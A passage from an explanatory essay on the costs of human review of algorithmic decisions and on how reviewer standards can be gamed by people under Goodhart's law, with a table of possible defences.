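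At $10 per review, however, checking everything would cost $100,000 and leave the organisation $40,000 worse off. If it could identify in advance the 500 decisions where an error might cost $1 million, reviewing only those would cost $5,000, add about $2,000 of small losses and still prevent the expected $100,000 loss. Picking those 500 is hard because some disasters come from cases that look routine.

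In the bail study, the remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, so another option is for an employer to let only its best reviewers overrule the machine. It would have to identify them from enough decisions to rule out luck, and keep testing them in case their skills declined.

### How a measurement becomes a ritual

Once money or a job depends on the result, any of these standards could become another routine that people go through to protect themselves. A measurement may be a good sign of careful work until it becomes a target, and then people look for the easiest way to reach it. This problem is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

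| Standard | Cheap way to meet it | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Catch planted errors | Memorise the fakes | Replace them often and run surprise tests with realistic cases |
| Decide first | Enter the most common answer every time | Score the first answers on difficult cases |
| Stay within a workload limit | Rush, or leave files open | Limit the pace and test accuracy |
| Keep the sampled error rate low | Define errors narrowly | Have outsiders read the sample |
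| Test oversight in advance | Use easy cases and the best staff | Let a regulator choose both |

Because cancer is rare in screening, a radiologist who entered "normal" for every first answer would nearly always be right.

Judging reviewers by how often they disagree with the machine is especially risky. Green notes that some European guidance treats a decision as automated if the reviewer agrees with the machine too often. Suppose an employer responds by expecting reviewers to reject 5% of the machine's answers, when only 1% are wrong. To meet that expectation over 1,000 cases, a reviewer would have to reject 50 answers, at least 40 of which would be correct.

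The defences in the table work best if reviewers can't predict the test, but the law usually has to tell people in advance what it requires. A regulator could meet both needs by publishing the catch rate reviewers must reach while keeping the test cases secret, as examiners do with a driving theory test. It would also help if someone other than the employer controlled the cases. The UK Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists the fictional threats airports may use, so an airport can't make up easy ones.
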